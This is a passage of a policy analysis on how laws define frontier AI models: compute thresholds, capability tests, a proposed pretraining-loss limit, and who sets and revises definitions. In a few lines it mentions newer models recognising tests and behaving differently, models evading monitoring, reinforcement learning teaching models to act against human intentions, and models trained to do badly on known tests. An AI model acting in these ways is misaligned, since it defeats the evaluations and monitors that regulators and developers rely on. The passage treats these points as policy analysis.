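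| Revenue or research spending | Poorly | Fairly easily, from audited accounts | Revenue slowly, spending faster | Startups and cheap followers |
| Distance behind the best model | Only compared with other models | Yes, for released models | Hardly at all | Followers beyond the cut-off |

### How a compute threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If a given level of ability takes *C*₀ operations now, then after *t* years it takes

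$$C(t)=\frac{C_0}{6^{t}}$$

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train can be matched with about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and with less than 10^25 after about 15 months (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years). Newsom signed SB 53, which uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in September 2025. By about January 2027, a developer could match a model that only just reached California's threshold when the bill was signed, and stay below even the EU's threshold of 10^25.

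The same decay takes about 25 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 12 months if it improves tenfold. Three years of sixfold annual gains would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4 from an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^23, the EU's lower threshold for general-purpose models. This probably overstates the reduction, since some techniques that save compute in large training runs may not work in small ones.

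Leading developers mostly use the savings to build better models instead of cheaper ones, so the number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. At the same time, more and more of the abilities the threshold once covered appear in models below it. France and Germany could therefore reasonably ask for a higher threshold, and Anthropic for a lower one. Lawmakers who want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, while those who want to cover only the leading few developers have to raise it as those developers train larger models. One number can't do both, so a law that requires officials to keep its threshold "up to date" should also state which of these goals the threshold is meant to serve.

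Training compute does not reflect every gain in a model's ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to inference-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The American state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses to answer questions, so a developer can let the same model reason for a hundred times as long without changing its legal status.

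### Testing for the danger itself

The most direct way to learn whether a model can help with a biological attack is to simulate one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes "threat simulations". Novices attempt a harmless version of the attack's main steps, some with a model's help and some without, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model contributes.

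Setting a legal threshold for such results is difficult. Suppose 12 of 100 people succeed with the model and 5 of 100 without it. The difference is 7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15. If the legal threshold were 5 points, this expensive trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below it.

A test may also understate what a model can do months later, because people can improve the model with better prompts, software tools and further training. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, considers the science of capability evaluation underdeveloped, partly because researchers can't predict how large these improvements will be. Newer models are also more likely to recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

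In their safety frameworks, developers specify in advance which dangerous capabilities they will test for. That works for a voluntary policy, but if a law relied on these lists, each developer could influence whether the law covered it.

### The exchange over pretraining loss

In late 2026 two leaders disagreed publicly about what to measure for a shared limit on development. Such a limit is much stricter than a threshold for filing reports, but the same measures could serve either purpose.

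Pretraining loss scores a model's predictions of the next token in text that it hasn't trained on:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same thing as e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they reward a model for doing tasks well, so it doesn't register what that stage adds.

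In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction is the main source of new AI abilities, including ones that nobody has thought to test for. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross the first one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects transformative new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know what they will be.

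One clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that more efficient training doesn't weaken it. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 with a sixth of the compute has still reached 0.70. But developers can reach the limit with little warning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to the losses OpenAI published and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the current best loss would take more than two years to reach at the old pace, but about four months at the new one.

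The slow years are just as much of a problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models had learned to reason in the meantime, mostly through training after pretraining. A regulator watching only the loss would have concluded that little was happening. Part of the pattern may come from the measurement, since OpenAI used a small set of text and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

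Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

1. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable.
2. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as good, at almost no cost.
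3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He also suggested tracking a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants to track AI's share of the work of developing new models, and progress in monitoring them.

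A hypothetical model in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates Kaplan's second objection. The model never uses the letter Z, so it gives a probability of zero to every token containing one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model could still write excellent software. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones. For example, if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, auditors may not be able to tell whether the company is cheating or has found a better method.

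Larsen and his co-authors still support a loss limit as part of a larger agreement. They think current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, any limit on pretraining alone would be too weak to last.

### Whom the two proposals favor

OpenAI's proposal could favor OpenAI for a purely technical reason. Each company splits text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's method produces many more tokens per word. This spreads the same uncertainty over more predictions, which lowers the average loss per token. If Anthropic's method produced 30% more tokens, an Anthropic model exactly as good at prediction as GPT-4o would have a loss of 0.904 / 1.3 ≈ 0.70 and would appear to have reached the range where Pachocki expects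 transformative abilities.

OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this wasn't hard. They were right that the adjustment is easy, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem. But the complaint was that OpenAI had left others to explain why a fair rule needed the adjustment.

A limit on loss would also not restrict reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. But OpenAI's loss is now falling faster than before, so the limit would constrain the company at an inconvenient time. If OpenAI had only wanted an advantage, it would probably have proposed the limit two years earlier. Publishing the figures also showed competitors where OpenAI stood.

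Kaplan's alternative would favor Anthropic if the capability scores came from Anthropic's own index. Otherwise, a self-interested Anthropic would have preferred a compute limit to tests of what its finished models can do, because most of its 2026 models used relatively little compute. The companies' motives would be easier to judge if a third party scored both companies' models on both measures. Larsen and his co-authors think at least a shared text for measuring loss would be fairly easy to create.

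Followers would gain more than either leader from a shared limit. If the leaders stop at 0.70 while a follower is at 0.85, the follower can keep improving until it reaches them. Larsen and colleagues add that the leaders would meanwhile accumulate better training methods they weren't using, which someone could leak or steal. So a leader's proposal to stop at a limit is fairly good evidence that it believes in the danger, though not conclusive, because each leader may also want to keep the other from pulling ahead.

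### Definitions relative to the best model

Lawmakers could avoid fixed numbers by defining the frontier relative to the best existing model. When its founders announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can do a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition would exclude every follower's model, as well as a leader's model that only matched the best existing one.

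*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses a wider definition that includes general-purpose systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". It recommends a basic level of auditing for all these systems and a deeper level for the companies closest to the frontier. At the deeper level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

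A relative definition needs no new vote when models improve. It also keeps the number of covered developers manageable and exempts startups that are two years behind. The main objection is that a model doesn't become safer because someone else builds a better one. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so 13 months later, when the definition no longer covers it. As with open weights, this matters more for biology than for software flaws, which companies can repair within the year.

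The size of the window can determine whether a model is included. Zhipu's open-weight model was about five months behind Claude Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. A one-year window would include it, but a three-month window probably wouldn't.

Measurement error is also large compared with the window. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro was about 7 points wide. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, that is half a year's progress, so a model that appears to be a year behind could be nine or fifteen months behind. Unreleased models make this worse. OpenAI's published losses include those of an internal model that was ahead of anything it had released. If such models count as the state of the art, a follower can drop out of coverage because of a system that no outsider has seen. Otherwise, the state of the art is defined without the most capable models in existence.

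### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. Whether the law covers a company could depend on its total spending on AI research and development.

A company-based law would close some gaps left by thresholds for individual models. If a laboratory has one model above 10^26 FLOP and six good ones below it, the law could cover all seven, along with experimental models the laboratory never sells. Brundage and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, also want auditors to examine the whole company. They argue that risk comes from the combination of software, computing hardware and management, and that a model can do harm even if a company uses it only internally.

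The spending trigger is the weak point. It exempts a small company with a dangerous specialized model, and a follower that cheaply distills a leader's work, even though that follower may have nearly the same capabilities. It also covers rich companies with mediocre models. Outsiders can check total spending from audited accounts, but a company such as Amazon has a lot of discretion over what it calls AI research. Revenue is harder to disguise, but it is an even worse measure of danger.

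These objections apply to using money as the trigger, not to putting duties on companies. A law could cover companies based on their models' tested ability and then regulate each company as a whole. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed something similar that June. It would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and use revenue and spending to identify very large developers. The draft bill that leaked four months later used 10^25 FLOP instead. Perhaps the drafters found a phrase like "capable enough" too vague for a company to know in advance whether it had to comply.

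### Combining the measures

When a rule relies on a single measure, developers have an incentive to change their score without changing the danger. The expert report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 therefore recommended using compute only as a first filter, an easy way to find models that deserve a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and thought lawmakers should state a policy's purpose before choosing a threshold to match it. They also wanted a way to change the number and to replace the measure when it stops working.

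An example shows what a first filter gains and loses. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 90% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones, and capability tests catch 80% and 10%. If the two make their mistakes independently, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Models to test | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 90) |
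|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 9 | 27 |
| Tests alone | 100 | 8 | 9 |
| Compute first, then tests | 36 | about 7 | about 3 |
| Either one is enough | 64 | about 10 | about 33 |

Filtering by compute first avoids most of the testing and exempts nearly all harmless models, but it misses the most dangerous ones. Later tests can't catch these models because only those above the compute threshold are tested. The threshold should therefore be low, and it should fall as training becomes more efficient. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example, would have missed DeepSeek's R1. Officials also need a way to bring in models that fall below the threshold, as the European Commission can under the criteria in Annex XIII.

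A sensible combination might start with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP that triggers only a standard set of tests. Developers whose models showed a dangerous capability would take on company-wide duties. Developers closest to the frontier would get the deepest audits, and companies with low revenue would be exempt only from duties with large fixed costs. Aramco would probably only have to take the tests. Anthropic's efficient models would be covered because of their capabilities, however much compute they used.

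This definition would still favor some developers over others. Open-weight followers with very capable models would be at the greatest disadvantage, since they can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. The cost of testing would also burden small developers more than OpenAI, unless a public body ran the tests for free. A follower that distilled a strong model using very little compute could escape the filter until officials noticed it.

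Lobbyists could weaken such a definition without changing its numbers, by requiring a model to meet both of two conditions instead of either one. Microsoft's 2025 request to make capability tests an optional alternative to compute would have had this effect, because the law would then have covered only models that met both the compute and capability conditions.

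## Who should set and revise the definition

Officials need help from the companies a definition will cover, because only the developers know how much compute their next models will use, how quickly their training is becoming more efficient and what their own tests have found. But a company that supplies this information usually also prefers a particular definition. Under a good procedure, officials get the information without letting the company decide whether the definition covers it.

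### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Suppose five actors propose thresholds of 10^25, 10^25, 10^26, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, and a regulator averages the exponents:

$$\frac{25+25+26+27+27}{5}=26$$

If one of the actors who want 10^27 asks for 10^30 instead, the average exponent rises from 26 to 26.6, which quadruples the threshold to about 4 × 10^26. The median, which is the middle proposal when they are put in order, stays at 10^26 however much that actor exaggerates.

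Officials who look for a compromise between the proposals they receive are doing something similar to averaging them, though no government literally does so. A company that expects such a compromise has a reason to start with an extreme demand.

If everyone has one favorite point on a line and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction, nobody can gain by misreporting their favorite under the median rule. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that any other rule with this property, if it treats everyone alike and depends only on their favorites, amounts to a median that includes some fixed extra votes. A legislature could use such votes to represent the public. For example, adding two fixed votes for 10^25 to the five proposals would lower the median to 10^25.

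Moulin's condition suits a company that acts on its beliefs, since it has a favorite threshold. It also roughly suits a company that only wants to avoid its own costs, because any threshold above its largest model will do. It can fail for a leader that wants to burden its rivals. Take the leader from the model of three developers, whose largest run used 10^26.5 FLOP, and suppose it gains 1 for each rival covered and pays only 0.5 to comply:

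| Threshold | Developers covered | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | None | 0 |
| 10^26 | The leader | −0.5 |
| 10^25 | The leader and the middle developer | +0.5 |

This leader prefers either a low or a high threshold to one in the middle. If it is one of the two actors that proposed 10^25, the median is 10^26, its worst outcome. If it asks for 10^27 instead, the median rises to 10^27 and the rule no longer covers it. Officials who take that request at face value will wrongly conclude that the leader wants an exemption most, when it would most like a low threshold.

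The median is also easy to manipulate by adding participants. If two trade associations join the five actors and both ask for 10^27, the median rises to 10^27. The theorem applies to points on a line, but a definition also involves choosing what to measure and which harms count. Officials can still learn from the theorem that an extreme proposal deserves no more weight than a moderate one.

### Making commenters disclose their stakes

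For each proposed threshold, a regulator could require every company to say which of its own and its rivals' models would be covered and roughly what compliance would cost. This has partial precedents. In 2013, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration asked people who submitted research on its silica dust rule to disclose who had funded that research. Germany's lobby register made Microsoft's request for a 10^26 threshold public, although Microsoft didn't have to explain whom the change would help.

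Such a duty would have been useful in 2026, when lawmakers and lobbyists argued about 10^25 and 10^26 for weeks before Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models. With a short answer from each developer, they would have known much earlier which models were affected.

The main problem with disclosure is confidentiality. Many developers treat training compute as a trade secret, so a regulator might have to collect the figures privately, and then outsiders couldn't check them. Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who didn't. Requiring numbers is probably safer than requiring a general statement of interest, because regulators can later compare the numbers with what happened.

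### Who may move the threshold

American bills have given officials very different powers to update a definition. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. California settled for a similar arrangement after the power to update the definition was removed from SB 53. Such recommendations are easy to ignore. The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead let a cabinet secretary add "any other capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" related to serious harm to national security or public safety, which could cover almost anything.

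The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) falls between these. In the July version, a new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but never lower them. The bill also requires this official to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking efficiency gains into account.

Those instructions conflict. If training a model to the same ability takes a sixth as much compute each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the law passed could be matched with about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the first review two years later. The official would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models with that ability, but could only leave it unchanged or exempt more of them.

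Allowing officials only to raise the threshold has an advantage, since a hostile official can't lower it to catch a small company the government dislikes. But the official could still raise it far enough to exempt a favored company. The bill makes this harder by requiring public notice and comment, a published explanation after each review, and at least 180 days before a change takes effect. With those protections, it would make more sense to allow limited changes in both directions.

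An office with delegated power to set and revise the definition also needs the expertise to do so. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts, and that the July bill dropped these provisions. An office that can't afford people who understand training runs will have to ask the developers where to set the threshold.

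### Expiry dates and early commitments

An expiry date forces officials to reconsider a rule. The FRONTIER Act uses one for emergency orders that suspend or restrict a model. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the government could renew a final order only by making a fresh finding of danger. Keeping a dangerous model off the market for a year would therefore take about four such findings. That is a reasonable requirement for a power that can shut down a company's main product.

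Expiry is riskier for a definition because companies need to know whether a law will cover a model before they spend heavily on training it, and because every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law. Much depends on what happens if the legislature doesn't act. If the duties lapse, opponents only have to block the renewal vote. If the compute threshold instead falls tenfold, the companies just below it have to make their case in public.

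The interval also has to suit the technology. The June draft of the federal bill would have overridden state laws for three years, which is a long time at the current pace of efficiency gains. Mollenkamp reported that the idea of such an override had previously drawn significant pushback.

Another approach is to set the rule before anyone knows whom it will cover. The leading developers raised little public objection to the 10^26 threshold in 2023, when no known model had reached it. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day delay gives much weaker protection, because a large developer probably already knows what it will be training in six months.

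OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave Microsoft certain rights until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many competing definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) traces how the terms changed. The terms in force from 2019 reportedly let OpenAI make the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so. In April 2026, they made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

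The public documents don't explain the changes, and the companies may have had other reasons for them. But people who accept a definition before it affects them are likely to try to revise it when it's about to. Lawmakers can do the same. A rule written early is also based on less information than a later one would be. A legislature could reduce that problem by setting a formula now, such as one that lowers the threshold each year as training becomes more efficient, though companies would then lobby over how to measure efficiency.

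### Flexible rules and disfavored companies

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave officials little discretion, since only Congress could strengthen its rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a bill overriding so many state laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

Purser is right that AI changes too quickly for rules that only Congress can update. But Anthropic has good reason to worry about official discretion, because an official who can revise a definition quickly can also revise it to target one company. The government had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and issued the export-control order that led the company to switch off two models.

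The White House's evaluation framework gives officials far more discretion than the FRONTIER Act would. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the government helps select. The order rules out mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

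The administration finished the framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. Officials briefed major AI companies privately on 4 August, according to the Center for AI Safety. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of these discussions. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text.

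Even the framework's treatment of open models was hard to follow from outside. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption on 5 August. A week later, WIRED reported that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they reached frontier capabilities.

The change had a plausible safety reason. The UK AI Security Institute had found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in their cyber abilities, whereas in 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But many developers of open models are followers, and they had to learn from the press that their own coverage had changed, while the leaders could ask officials in person.

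Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That overstates what the order does, since participation is voluntary, but a company that has watched the government use export controls against Anthropic might hesitate to refuse.

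The government rejected the whole request on 30 October, despite an agreement it had made with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. The government cited national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. Twenty-eight of the records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared. The earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have approved partners before they finished the rules.

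Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could use them to learn which capabilities worry the NSA. These reasons don't justify hiding who can revise the threshold, whether open models count or how a company can challenge a decision. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the designation against a disfavored company, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had. The FRONTIER Act's published explanations wouldn't prevent favoritism, but they would give courts and journalists a record to examine.

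### Experts without a stake in the answer

The NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. These centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers.

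According to the proposal, an extra assessor would take time and resources, but this is manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. A more serious problem is that the centers, though independent of the companies, depend on the Defense Department, which has its own dispute with Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem because the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, who might be lenient with a client. To limit this, the bill requires verifiers to report their funding sources and prove their independence from the AI industry. Congress's auditors would also report on that independence every year.

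Experts change employers too. Two contributors to Ziosi's guide to SB 53 went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but an expert who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. A ban on taking jobs with developers for a year or two would help, but it would discourage some of the best candidates.

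### Auditing who controls a definition

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a way to examine definitions of AGI, which can differ on whether the same system counts as AGI. One part scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, such as whether it provides a usable test and stays comparable over time. The other part audits who controls the definition, recording who wrote it, who has an interest in the result, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it.

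The audit doesn't produce a score, and it doesn't treat an interest as proof that a definition is wrong. Applied to the term "covered frontier model" in the June order, it gives these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting other officials |
| Who has an interest? | The NSA, which can get early access to powerful models; developers, which may face delays; and trusted partners, which get access before the public |
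| Who certifies? | The NSA director |
| Who can check or appeal? | Nobody, under the order |
| Who may revise it? | The same group of officials, with no public schedule or duty to explain changes |

The audit shows the same concentration of power that the Federation of American Scientists criticized. Finding it didn't require a specialist, because the order is short and public. The unpublished framework may contain an appeal procedure that would change the fourth answer.

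But the audit leaves out which developers the definition covers. If the NSA director chose a threshold that only Anthropic's models met, the audit would produce almost the same answers as it would for a threshold that covered every leading developer. Auditors should therefore also ask which companies the definition covers now and which it will probably cover in two years. If the threshold is classified, an outside assessor with security clearance would have to answer those questions.

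The method is also largely untested. Aguilera Briones chose and scored all the examples, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent raters would agree. The question about interests seems especially likely to divide them. For example, early access to a model that finds software flaws could help the NSA both protect American networks and break into foreign ones.
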